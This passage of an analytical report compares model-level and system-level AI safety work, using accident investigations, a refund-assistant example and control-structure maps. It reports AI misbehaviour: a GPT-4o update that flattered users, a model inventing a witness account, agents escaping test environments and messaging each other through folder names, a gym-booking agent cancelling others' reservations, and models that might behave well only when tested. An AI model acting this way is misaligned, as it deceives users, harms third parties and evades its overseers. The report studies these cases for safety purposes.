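| GPT-4o update | The model flattered people, against OpenAI's written standard | The training signal and the user test relied on the same kind of feedback |
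| False tip | The model invented a witness's account | A test connected the model to a real police form without a timely check |

Both descriptions of each accident are accurate. When harm requires several conditions at once, removing any one of them prevents it, so each is equally a cause. Percentage shares of the blame don't mean much either, because if a change to any one of four layers would have prevented a crash, each layer is 100% responsible and the shares add up to 400%.

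Investigators therefore have to choose what to record. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. The perception software does not appear in this statement, so someone counting causes from it would record six, none of them in the model. Yet Uber's simulation suggests that better software would have prevented the crash.

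The NTSB had good reason to choose this way because Uber's software was still under development. Everyone expected it to make mistakes, and the operator and backup brakes were there to make those mistakes harmless. For a finished car with no one at the wheel, the same agency might well put the software first. The choice depends on what an investigator thinks each part should have been able to do, so it is a judgement about responsibility as well as physical causes.

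The number of "system" causes also depends on how finely an investigator divides the surroundings. Suppose two investigators study the same accident, and both find a fault in the model. The first also finds a fault in "management", and reports that half the causes lay outside the model. The second divides management into hiring, training, supervision, risk assessment and reporting, finds a fault in each, and reports that five of the six causes, or 83%, lay outside the model. An investigator could likewise raise the model's share by counting its training data, reward signals and missing tests as separate faults.

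The cause an investigator finds also depends on where they start. When Anthropic first disclosed the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, it explained that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In its September assessment, Anthropic still named the misconfiguration but also examined the models' alignment. The test instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, which misled it about its surroundings much as an outdated test misled the operators at Shell Moerdijk. An engineer who starts with the network settings will find the open connection, while an alignment researcher who starts with the transcripts will find a model that entered other people's systems.

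Outsiders disagreed about GPT-4o in a similar way. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who thought the company had trained a model with different goals from those it wanted. The same article reported that a well-known hacker had compared system prompts from before and after the withdrawal and believed the prompt could explain the flattery. OpenAI's later account supports Adler more, because it traces the flattery to training. But the emergency change to the prompt shows that the prompt could also influence the behaviour.

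More thorough investigations tend to find more causes outside the part that failed last. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority of the country's 36,560 road deaths in 2018 to human error. The same testimony presented lessons from the Tempe crash, for which the NTSB had spent months examining Uber's staffing, training and supervision. Some of this contrast is real, because a large company's test programme differs from ordinary driving, but some of it probably reflects how closely the crashes were investigated.

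Hindsight makes organizational causes look more decisive than they were. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Uber also lacked a safety manager on trips when nothing happened, so that alone can't explain why one trip ended in a death. It may still have raised the risk on every trip. To estimate by how much, an investigator would need to compare Uber with companies that managed safety better, or compare one-operator trips with two-operator trips. The final seconds of one trip don't allow that comparison. The same hindsight applies to the testers' doubts about GPT-4o, which attracted attention only because the release went badly.

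This weakens one kind of evidence for the whole-system view. Raji and Dobbe found that investigators rarely blamed technical malfunctions, but that may partly reflect what those investigators counted as a cause. The same problem weakens evidence for the model-level view just as much, because a company that stops its inquiry at the first faulty output will always find the model at fault. A count of causes would be more informative if two investigators classified each accident independently, using a list of layers fixed in advance, and published how often they disagreed.

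## When is the trained model the right unit?

Counts of past causes depend heavily on who investigates, so they are a poor guide to where developers should work next. A more useful question is what changing the model can achieve that changing its surroundings cannot. Two essays from 2024 gave seemingly opposite answers.

### An email like any other

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that most AI safety questions can't be answered without knowing how and where people will use the model. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to get them to open a harmful link or attachment. The email's text may contain nothing malicious, only an urgent deadline and a request to click. The harmful content is in the web page or attachment, which the model writing the email doesn't have access to. To stop a model from ever writing phishing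 emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails, including ordinary marketing.

They found the same pattern in bioterrorism and disinformation. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would be about biology in general, and a propagandist can ask a model to summarise true news stories and add the misleading context separately.

A model that lacks context can follow all its rules and still help a criminal. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt measured this effect by having a model that refuses harmful requests do the harmless-looking part of a harmful task. Missing context is a deeper problem than people tricking models into breaking their rules, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers might be able to fix.

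Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse "must primarily be located outside models", at the places where attackers use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They still wanted developers to test models for new abilities that defenders should prepare for, but to stop testing whether people can misuse a model, since the answer is always yes.

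Narayanan and Kapoor also limited their claim mainly to misuse, and thought it applied less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. Even within misuse, they made exceptions for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented. A developer can still make a model refuse all nude images, which they considered a worthwhile trade-off. The model lacks context for both emails and nude images, but refusing all nude images blocks less legitimate use than refusing all emails would.

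O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its context. He thought blanket statements ruling out either were unhelpful, and that finding the best place to intervene takes skill.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Let h(m, c) be the expected harm from model m in context c. Safety is a property of the model in the strict sense only if h does not depend on c, which is almost never true. O'Keefe's conclusion requires only that some other model m′ has h(m′, c) < h(m, c) in the contexts that matter, without being too much less useful. A model that refuses to make sexual images of children meets this condition, but one that refuses to write emails does not, because it gives up too much usefulness.

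### What has changed since 2024

The argument from missing context depends on how people divide up the work. A chatbot that writes one email has only that email as context. An agent that picks the targets, writes the email and builds the web page also has the harmful part in its context, so its developer can train it to refuse. A criminal can still split the job among several models, but then has to do more to connect the pieces.

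The essay's judgement about hacking has held up less well. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that open models, whose weights anyone can download, added little risk by automating the search for software flaws. More generally, they thought open and closed releases might not differ much in safety. This may have been right for the models of 2024. By 2026, according to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute was warning that the hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

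The essay itself gives a reason to expect a difference. A company that hosts a closed model can review hundreds of requests from one account, which reveals much more about a user's purpose than any single request. Narayanan and Kapoor called this far easier than building safety into the model, but nobody can do it when a criminal runs a copy of a model on their own computer.

Their advice to use tests as an early warning looks better now than it did then. The institute tracks by how many months open models trail the best closed ones at hacking, so defenders can roughly estimate how long they have to prepare.

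### One model in thousands of products

Suppose 5,000 firms build assistants on the same hosted model, and the model tends to accept forged receipts. If each firm has to add its own check and 90% do it properly, 500 assistants remain exposed. If the laboratory corrects the model instead, all 5,000 assistants improve at once, including those built by firms that don't know about the problem.

Faults spread in the same way. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) points out that institutions usually pass an important judgement through several people, who can catch one another's mistakes. A model merges much of that judgement into one set of weights. A flaw in the guidelines for rating its answers, for example, reaches every product at once unless something downstream catches it. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. This makes work on the model more valuable, but it also means that a bad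 correction does more harm, as OpenAI found when its GPT-4o update began flattering people.

Reusing a model in many products does not make it easier to declare the model safe. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes how hard it is to assess even an electric motor apart from its vehicle. A car industry standard allows engineers to analyse such a part out of context, but they have to consider every possible arrangement, since one motor might drive a single wheel and another a whole axle. McDermid and colleagues have found this more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor. Reuse is a good reason to correct general faults in the model, but testing the model alone can't show that each buyer's product is safe.

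### When the weights are public

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that developers who publish a model's weights can do less to restrict access, monitor use or update protections than they could with a hosted service. They also cannot recall the files. The safeguards they still control are the ones they build into the weights before release.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to use this control in October 2026. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyberattack material from the text and the practice tasks used in training, but kept general coding skills. It then compared the model with a similar version trained without these cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

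| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| V4.1-Flash, an open model from the rival company DeepSeek | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 percentage points from one model to the next. The cuts reduced that increase by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. K3.1 Pro was still fairly capable at hacking, but the reduction kept it below DeepSeek's model on this test, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

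One likely reason is that hacking draws on the general coding skills that Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and leaving material out of the later training presumably did not erase what K3 had already learned.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a report by the UK's AISI, shows how much ability was left. On three simulated networks, Kimi did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, although neither model completed the hardest one. People could download Kimi's weights in November, only five months after Anthropic's release.

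*Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, separates controls on training data, changes to the weights and guardrails around the deployed model. It argues for combining all three because each tends to fail in its own way. After a public release, the guardrails depend on whoever runs the model, who may not want any. The model is then the right unit for the developer, mainly because the developer can control little else. The stronger control is the decision whether to publish the weights at all, which managers make before release. Once the weights are public, Narayanan and Kapoor's outer defences matter more, since software owners can still fix the flaws that such a model would find.

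### Treating the model as untrusted

A capable model with bad aims might defeat the safeguards around it. Google DeepMind's second line of defence, which limits and monitors a model in case its training has failed, works only if the safeguards are stronger than the model. If safeguards eventually stop being strong enough, the model's aims will matter most.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and elsewhere, recommends building agents so that their security does not depend on the model behaving well. Operating systems already treat programs this way, because any program might be hostile. In such an agent, the model proposes an action, and separate software called a reference monitor checks the action against a written policy before it takes effect. A blocked action does not count as a security failure, whatever made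 the model propose it.

The researchers examined eleven real attacks on agents. They found that information had flowed somewhere it should not have in all eleven, and that the agent had more access than its task required in at least six. They assigned these labels afterwards, so the exercise doesn't prove that an engineer following the principles would have prevented each attack. It does suggest that the same few weaknesses recur in products built on different models.

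People who favour model-level work argue that a robust enough model would make such controls unnecessary. The paper accepts that model-level defences can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that outer controls add expense, slow the system down and make it less useful. But it gives two reasons not to rely on the model alone. First, instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model may misjudge what its user has authorised. Second, a model's behaviour can vary from one run to the next or change when an attacker alters its input, whereas a monitor applies the same rule each time.

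The opposite objection is that no outer control can hold a sufficiently capable model. The paper tests this against an incident at OpenAI. During internal training and evaluation, with some of the model-level safeguards switched off, agents escaped their isolated environments. They then compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without an outside attacker directing them. The researchers conclude that the isolation was incomplete because some requests went unchecked, information passed between environments that should have been separate, and the agents could reach more than they needed. They think the incident shows that containment is hard to build, but not that it is impossible.

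This reply is hard to refute, because an analyst can attribute any escape afterwards to a failure to apply one of the principles. Better evidence would be a test, with terms the researchers set beforehand, in which an agent tries and fails to escape an environment built to these principles. The incident also provides little evidence about how the two kinds of defence work together, since OpenAI had deliberately weakened one of them.

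The more persuasive part of the reply is about how engineers improve each kind of defence. If they tighten a policy so that it permits only some of the actions it used to permit, everything the old policy blocked stays blocked, as long as the monitor works. Retraining a model doesn't guarantee this, because correcting one behaviour can make another worse. People can also read a policy and check it against a specification, which they can't yet do with a model's weights.

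Writing the policy remains difficult. An engineer can easily cap a refund, but "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive in each case. The researchers list translating such wishes into exact rules as an open problem. Their position also covers only actions that pass through a checkpoint, so it leaves out flattery, invented facts and deception inside the model.

### Why safe models are not enough

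The system-level view is compatible with all of this. Kroll and colleagues say that they do not dismiss technical work on AI, but they argue that organisations determine what it achieves. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, it sold bonds at a loss and a run on its deposits followed. A better test would not have helped, because the existing one had already revealed the risk. Similarly, a laboratory could build an excellent test for deception and gain nothing from it if the people who run the test cannot delay a release.

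Kroll and colleagues also object to treating a large model as a single part, because it looks simple on a diagram but combines data, inputs and many human decisions. They cite software that American health services used to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers trained it to predict medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Because the United States spends less on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. The developers had worried about bias but did not see that predicting costs would cause it.

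Tests of whether the software predicted costs accurately would have missed this fault. The fix is still to change the model, by training it on a better measure of illness. Finding a problem may require looking well beyond the weights, even when the best solution is to change them.

A company also cannot add good judgement the way it adds a component. Kroll and colleagues warn that appointing an official critic achieves little if that person lacks independence, information, protection or influence over decisions.

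Singhal applies a similar criticism to frontier safety frameworks, in which AI developers say which abilities would be dangerous and what safeguards they would then add. An international standard defines safety as freedom from risk that is intolerable by society's values, while security means enforcing an owner's policy. By these definitions, Singhal argues, the frameworks provide security rather than safety, because the developer chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. Locking up a gun makes it secure, but a society becomes safe from guns through laws, training and norms. The "conscience fallacy" of the title is the belief that a system is safe because its most visible part has been taught to refuse.

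Singhal accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary and says that the argument is about definitions, not effectiveness. This limits the argument's practical use, since a funder choosing between better training and better oversight needs to know which reduces more harm. Singhal's first proposal is to regulate training data before regulating the model. Singhal cites an experiment in which researchers further trained GPT-4o on insecure code and it then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. Better data rules would reduce that risk by changing what the model learns, so they partly work through the model.

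### Safety that begins before the test

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have borrowed the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. In aerospace or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. The paper finds that safety cases for advanced AI mostly argue from tests made shortly before release. It argues that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it passes its tests.

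Their own example argues that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe. It covers two dangerous events: a model that hides its real aims, and a model that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the developer must give evidence from development, deployment and the period after release. For weapons, the reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. The danger comes partly from weapons-related material in the training data, which developers can't remove completely at this scale.
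2. Training on human feedback makes the model refuse many harmful requests, but not all.
3. A further method, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers, reduces the remaining risk.
4. A named person decides whether to accept what is left, including the risk that human feedback has made the model more inclined to flatter people.

The last item is the most useful because it shows that one safeguard can create another hazard. An argument based only on whether the model refuses weapons questions would omit the flattery. Yet the first three items all concern the model or its training data, so Feakins and colleagues are asking developers to examine a longer period and more decisions while still working on the model.

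The comparison with aircraft is also limited. An engineer can usually explain why a thicker blade will survive a bird strike, but AI developers often learn what a training decision has done only by testing the result. Records of careful decisions deserve less weight when nobody can predict the decisions' effects, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests of the finished model than it would in aerospace. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect that many quantitative methods from other industries will not work well for advanced AI.

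### When a part works against the rest

Safety engineers developed much of their practice for people who want to avoid accidents. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to generally assume that operators acted in good faith, and FRAM assumes that no part of the system works against its controls. These assumptions are reasonable for pilots and nurses but may be wrong for a model that pursues its own aim.

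Leveson answers that STPA covers intentional causes as well as accidental ones. She and William Young proposed a joint method for safety and security that, as Singhal describes it, starts from unacceptable losses and works down to the constraints that would prevent them. This answer is convincing for much of an analysis, because a refund tool that caps the total paid on each order prevents excess refunds whether the cause is a forgetful customer, a thief or a scheming model.

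Intent matters more when analysts list the ways an unsafe action could happen. Suppose there are 100 equally likely accidental routes to a hazard. If the analysts find and close 95 of them, accidents fall by 95%. But if a capable model is searching for a route, the remaining five may be enough, and the benefit of closing the others depends on how long the model takes to find one that is still open. Analysts using STPA can include the model's intention in a scenario, but the method doesn't guarantee that they have thought of every route the model might find.

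An analyst can avoid part of this problem by assuming nothing about the model. The contracts for the refund assistant included a guarantee that the model would never request more than the retailer owes. An analyst who treats the model as untrusted deletes that guarantee and requires the refund tool to prevent overpayment whatever the model requests. The argument then no longer depends on the model's aims, but it does depend on the model having no control over the tool or the payment log.

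This works for harmful actions but much less well for harmful omissions. A monitor can block a refund the retailer doesn't owe, but it can't make the model request one the retailer does owe. The retailer could have staff review every refused claim, but that would remove much of the reason for using the assistant. For harder work, such as looking for flaws in a reactor design, reviewers might have to repeat the whole task to discover that the model had withheld something.

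A strategic model can also affect what its overseers believe. A broken sensor in an ordinary control loop doesn't change its behaviour when someone inspects it, but a model might behave well whenever it recognises a test. More feedback of the same kind would then only make its overseers more confident in it. Systems methods can identify this misplaced confidence as a cause of accidents, as Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues did with STAMP. Fixing the problem requires either better evidence about the model itself, for instance from research into what its weights compute, or a training method that gives the model better aims.

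The case for treating the trained model as the unit is therefore strongest when a hazard comes from withheld effort, or from judgements that nobody outside the model can easily check. When engineers can prevent the danger with a defined limit on actions, such as a cap on payments, a control outside the model is usually better because it works whether the model is good or bad.

### Joining upstream and downstream safety

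McDermid and colleagues propose connecting the two kinds of work. They use "upstream" safety to mean assessing a model's general abilities, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, and "downstream" safety to mean assessing a product where people use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its force when it touches frail people. If the same robot works in a factory, the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

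They want analysts to be able to trace a risk from one kind of assessment to the other, partly so that the right people can take responsibility for it. Each kind of assessment should also inform the other. If a shipping company adapts a language model to plan voyages for autonomous vessels, its engineers need to know the model's limitations before they can analyse the hazards at sea. Upstream researchers, in turn, could use the downstream idea of common-mode failures to judge how strong a set of guardrails is.

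One obstacle is that the two fields describe danger differently. Google DeepMind sets thresholds for abilities such as carrying out automated cyberattacks. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether such an ability helps or harms depends on the application, so it is neither a hazard nor a failure in the engineering sense. They compare it to an aircraft engine breaking apart, which can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Engineers call this a "particular risk" and examine its effects across the whole aircraft.

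They also question a DeepMind safeguard level that calls for keeping incidents below a set number. For severe harm, any number above zero seems too high. They suggest defining an "incident" as an occasion when a safeguard has to act, so that several safeguards would have to fail before anyone was hurt. Such a target is reassuring only if someone has checked that the safeguards do not tend to miss the same attempts.

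For the refund assistant, the laboratory could tell the retailer how often the model misreads order records and which kinds it tends to misread. The retailer could report which of those errors cost customers money, so that the laboratory knows what to correct first. Both would have to share more than they usually do, because downstream analysis requires seeing the design. They would also have to keep up with each other's changes, because each new model makes the retailer's analysis out of date.

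## How could a map show interactions as well as parts?

Before the laboratory and the retailer can trace a risk from one to the other, they need to know how their parts connect. Listing every possible connection soon becomes impractical. The refund assistant has only six parts (the model, the policy text, the order database, the refund tool, the approving staff and the managers), which form 15 pairs. But a hazard may involve more than two parts, and counting every group of two or more gives 57 combinations. For *n* parts the number is 2ⁿ − *n* − 1, so a product with 20 parts has 1,048,555.

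Software testers face the same problem with combinations of settings. *TestifAI* (2026) describes their usual solution, a small set of tests that covers every combination of any two settings, or any three or four. This works if most failures depend on only a few settings. Similarly, a map of 20 parts that included only groups of two to four would list 6,175 combinations instead of over a million.

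The evidence for that assumption is mixed. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites research in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. But in *An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing* (2020), tests of all pairs found on average 52% of the faults that researchers had planted in train-control software, and tests of all groups of four found only 60%. The 2020 paper suggests that tests might find more if they took timing into account. Timing matters for the double refund too, because the second request has to arrive before the database updates, and an analyst could go through all 20 groups of three without thinking of that.

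### From combinations to links

A control structure shortens the list by keeping only the links through which one part directs another or reports to it. In the refund assistant, 7 of the 15 pairs have such a link, and two of those pairs have links in both directions, for a total of nine links.

The analyst can then look for loops. The double refund happens in the loop from the refund tool to the database, to the model and back to the tool. Only one other group of three parts forms a loop: the tool, the database and the staff, who could, for the same reason, approve a large refund twice. The analyst therefore has two groups of three to examine first instead of 20.

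This works only if the diagram includes the links that matter. Lu and Bengio give an example from the OpenAI incident in which agents escaped their test environments. OpenAI meant to keep the test sessions separate, but as early as May 2026 the agents found they could leave notes for one another in the service that supplied software packages. OpenAI rebuilt the service in July, which erased the notes, and the agents started writing messages in folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A diagram of the intended design would have connected each agent to the package service but not to other agents. A careful analyst might still have noticed the path, since agents that can read and write in the same place can communicate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists mapping the interactions between agents as a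 way to manage risks that nobody can trace to a single agent.

Missing links can be just as important. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) describes a program that reduces the computing quota of any Google service that uses less than its share. In 2021, it received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota that was far too low. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could step in, but it didn't notify anyone, and the reduction caused a significant outage. A list of safeguards would have included the delay, but a control structure would also have shown that the delay was useless because no report of the pending change reached a person.

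### Adding outer layers

Published work suggests three designs for a better map: outer layers, nested assurance and the control structure itself. These were developed for other purposes, such as sorting evaluations or analysing one kind of company. Applying them to a map of interventions and comparing them is this report's own work.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) sorts evaluations into three layers. The capability layer covers technical parts, such as training data, the model, its outputs and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, a capability test could measure how often a system gets facts wrong, a human interaction study could measure whether people believe the errors,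 and a systemic study could look for changes in public trust in the media.

Weidinger and colleagues base the outer layers on Leveson's argument against examining components separately. An outer-layer evaluation tests the inner parts together, so researchers can measure the result of an interaction without first listing the combinations. If the retailer let a few thousand customers use the assistant for a week and then checked the payment ledger, it might well find double refunds even if it had never suspected the database. The retailer would still have to work out which part or link to change.

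It is also easy to count the evaluations in each layer. When Weidinger and colleagues sorted the evaluations they knew of in October 2023, they found few outside the capability layer. Researchers still use the framework, for instance in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among the people who label training data.

Interactions are harder to include. Weidinger and colleagues write that the layers affect one another and have gradual boundaries. For example, the opinions of the people who rate a model's answers influence what the model learns. A table that assigns each evaluation to one layer can't show a loop like this. The capability layer also combines the model with its filters, so a funder couldn't use it to separate model-level from system-level work.

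### Treating each system as a part of the next

The second design builds on Lu and Bengio's point that an assured system can become a component at the next level up. They place supervisory models, ordinary software controls, independent checks and monitoring around the system. They also want developers to collect evidence from every level so that people can judge whether the safeguards work together.

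Nesting reduces the number of combinations in the refund assistant from 57 to 9, because each assessment involves only a few parts. The model and the policy text make one combination. The model with its scaffold, the database and the refund tool make four. The complete AI system, the staff and the managers also make four.

However, nesting can hide a hazard that crosses levels. The staff read the same order database as the model, but the outermost assessment doesn't show the database separately from the AI system. If the engineers report only that the assistant passed its tests, the people who assess staff approvals won't know that the order record can be hours out of date. The engineers need to report that limit too, much as a contract between components states what each one guarantees.

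Some interactions also occur between systems with no common owner. In another of Lu and Bengio's cases, an Australian man asked his personal AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym's booking software did not check whether the agent was allowed to cancel other people's reservations. The agent removed the person at the front of the list and could not undo it. An assessment at the next level up would have had to cover both the agent and the booking software, but it isn't clear who would have done it.

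### Using the control structure as the map

Carlucci and colleagues come closest to using a control structure as a map. For their invented AI company, they list 15 controllers and 9 controlled processes. These 24 items could form 276 pairs, but the table of control relationships has only 21 rows. Each row lists a controller, its action, the process it acts on and the feedback it receives. Gaps in the public sources appear as "absent", so the table also records missing links.

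*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* explains how common safety measures fit into this form. Monitoring provides feedback, and emergency procedures define control actions. A request from an outside reviewer is a control action, and the developer's response is feedback. Model test results inform what the overseers believe about the model.

Converting an existing list of measures into a map of interactions would take a lot of work. Saeri and colleagues found that documents use terms such as "red teaming" for different actions by different people. For each of their 831 measures, an analyst would have to establish who does what to whom before drawing any links.

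A simpler option is to record links in a table instead of a diagram. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) does this for 32 families of threats to AI agents. It has separate fields for the part each family affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the kinds of agent arrangement in which researchers have tested it. Two attacks could both affect an agent's reasoning, for example, though one may come through a tool and the other through a message from another agent. A map that recorded only the affected part would group them together.

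These fields do not record the order of events, so they could not represent the delay behind the double refund, but they can still reveal gaps. Of the 22 experimental studies that Baek and colleagues examined closely, 16 tested single agents and only 6 tested groups, and human oversight received less attention than attacks through prompts, memory or tools. They caution that these findings describe their selection, not the whole field, because they included only studies with public code, data or similar material.

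### Ten interventions, filed twice

Suppose the retailer has adopted ten interventions, and someone files them by the smallest unit that contains the part they act on:

| Unit | Interventions |
|---|---|
| Model | 1. Train it further on fraudulent refund stories<br>2. Test it on invented orders |
| Scaffold | 3. Rewrite an ambiguous rule about return dates<br>4. Add examples of correct decisions to the prompt |
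| AI system | 5. Make the refund tool reject requests without a valid order number<br>6. Make the refund tool send requests above €200 to staff<br>7. Limit who can edit the order database |
| Sociotechnical system | 8. Train staff to recognise false claims<br>9. Show staff the customer's full history with each request<br>10. Lower the managers' hourly target for approvals |

Every layer has at least two interventions. A more detailed map with a row for each of the six parts would have no empty rows either, since the managers and the database have one intervention each and the other parts have two each.

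On the control structure, interventions 1 and 2 belong to the model itself, 7 to the database and 8 to the staff. The other six affect what passes along a link:

| Link | What it carries | Interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text → model | Refund rules | 3, 4 |
| Model → refund tool | Refund requests | 5 |
| Refund tool → staff | Requests above €200 | 6 |
| Staff → refund tool | Approvals and refusals | **None** |
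| Refund tool → order database | Payment records, copied overnight | **None** |
| Order database → model | Order record | **None** |
| Order database → staff | Order record and customer history | 9 |
| Managers → staff | Hourly target | 10 |
| Staff → managers | Approvals per hour, costs | **None** |

Four of the nine links have no intervention, and two of those are in the loop that causes the double refund. The table also shows a weakness in intervention 9. Staff now see the customer's full history, but it comes from a database that doesn't yet contain today's payments.

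Two useful links are missing. Nothing leads to the policy text, because the retailer has not decided who keeps it up to date. Managers also receive no reports of wrong payments. A map of only the existing links would omit both problems, so the retailer should add rows marked "absent", as Carlucci and colleagues did.

An empty row shows where to look for a hazard, but the best fix may act on a different link. Faster updates would improve the link from the refund tool to the database. A stronger fix is to make the tool check each request against its live payment log, which acts on the link from the model to the tool. That link already has intervention 5, which rejects requests without a valid order number but does not stop a second request with a valid one. Counting a link as safe because it has one intervention would repeat the mistake of the layer map.

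The retailer can avoid this by adding a column for the unsafe control action that each intervention is meant to prevent. The important entry is UCA-2, the request that leads to the double refund, and none of the ten interventions prevents it.

The ten interventions are invented, so they can't show how often real maps hide such gaps. The retailer's list could also have included the payment check, and then both tables would have contained it.

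### What the designs cost

A control structure quickly grows too large to use. Carlucci and colleagues obtained about 250 loss scenarios from only seven control actions, or about 36 for each. At that rate, their full table of 21 relationships would produce about 750. They left out detail because a complete model of monitoring, code review and incident response would have been too dense. Falzone and Sloss had a similar problem with Google's older diagrams of how data moves through its software. When a diagram had more than 100 items, engineers did not know where to start.

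In *STPA intro*, Thomas recommends starting with an abstract diagram and adding detail step by step. Analysts can keep a control structure manageable by nesting it, for instance by drawing the AI system as one box and showing its parts only when they need to. Falzone and Sloss report that each STPA analysis at Google takes some engineer-weeks, which they consider relatively little because the analyses have found hundreds of scenarios. A retailer could reasonably spend that long on a system that pays out millions of euros, but probably not on one that answers questions about opening hours.

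A control structure also depends heavily on the deployment. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, analysts should be able to reuse many elements for other deployments and perhaps other products. This seems plausible for a group of retailers that use the same software. But if one updates its database immediately and another overnight, their diagrams may have the same boxes and arrows even though the double refund can occur at only one of them. Carlucci and colleagues also expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same sources.

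Counting interventions is unreliable on a control structure. On a layer map, each intervention counts once and the shares add up to 100%, but on a control structure one intervention may affect several links. Faster database updates, for example, would improve the records that both the model and the staff receive. An analyst who divides one link into three also changes the total. It is useful for the retailer to know that four of its nine links have no intervention, but it can't conclude from this that it is safer than a competitor with ten empty links out of twenty.

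General research is also hard to place on a control structure. Interpretability research on a model's weights fits easily into the capability layer or the innermost level of a nested map. It has no place on the retailer's diagram, because the retailer neither trains the model nor examines its weights. On a diagram of the laboratory, it could count as feedback from the model to its developers. But a single arrow would then represent the whole field, and a funder could not tell whether researchers had studied how models deceive people or only how they add numbers.

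| Purpose | Most suitable design | Reason | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing research funds | Outer layers | General research has a place, and funders can count projects | A well-funded layer may leave important links without any work |
| Analysing one deployment | Control structure | Analysts can trace a hazard along commands and feedback | It takes weeks and needs revision when the system changes |
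| Assigning duties between organisations | Nested assurance | Each supplier can state what it has checked and what it has not | Nobody may be responsible for links between separately owned systems |
| Assigning duties within an organisation | Control structure | Each action needs a named owner who receives feedback | The chart may not match how people actually work |

A funder can learn something about interactions without drawing a control structure for every AI product. It could keep the layers for its budget and ask each applicant which link, if any, the work would improve, using broad types such as "from a monitor to the person who can stop the model". Applicants with interpretability projects could leave the question blank or name the decision that their results would inform. The answers would not add up to neat percentages, but the funder would notice if hundreds of projects improved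 monitors and none improved how quickly a warning reaches someone who can act on it.
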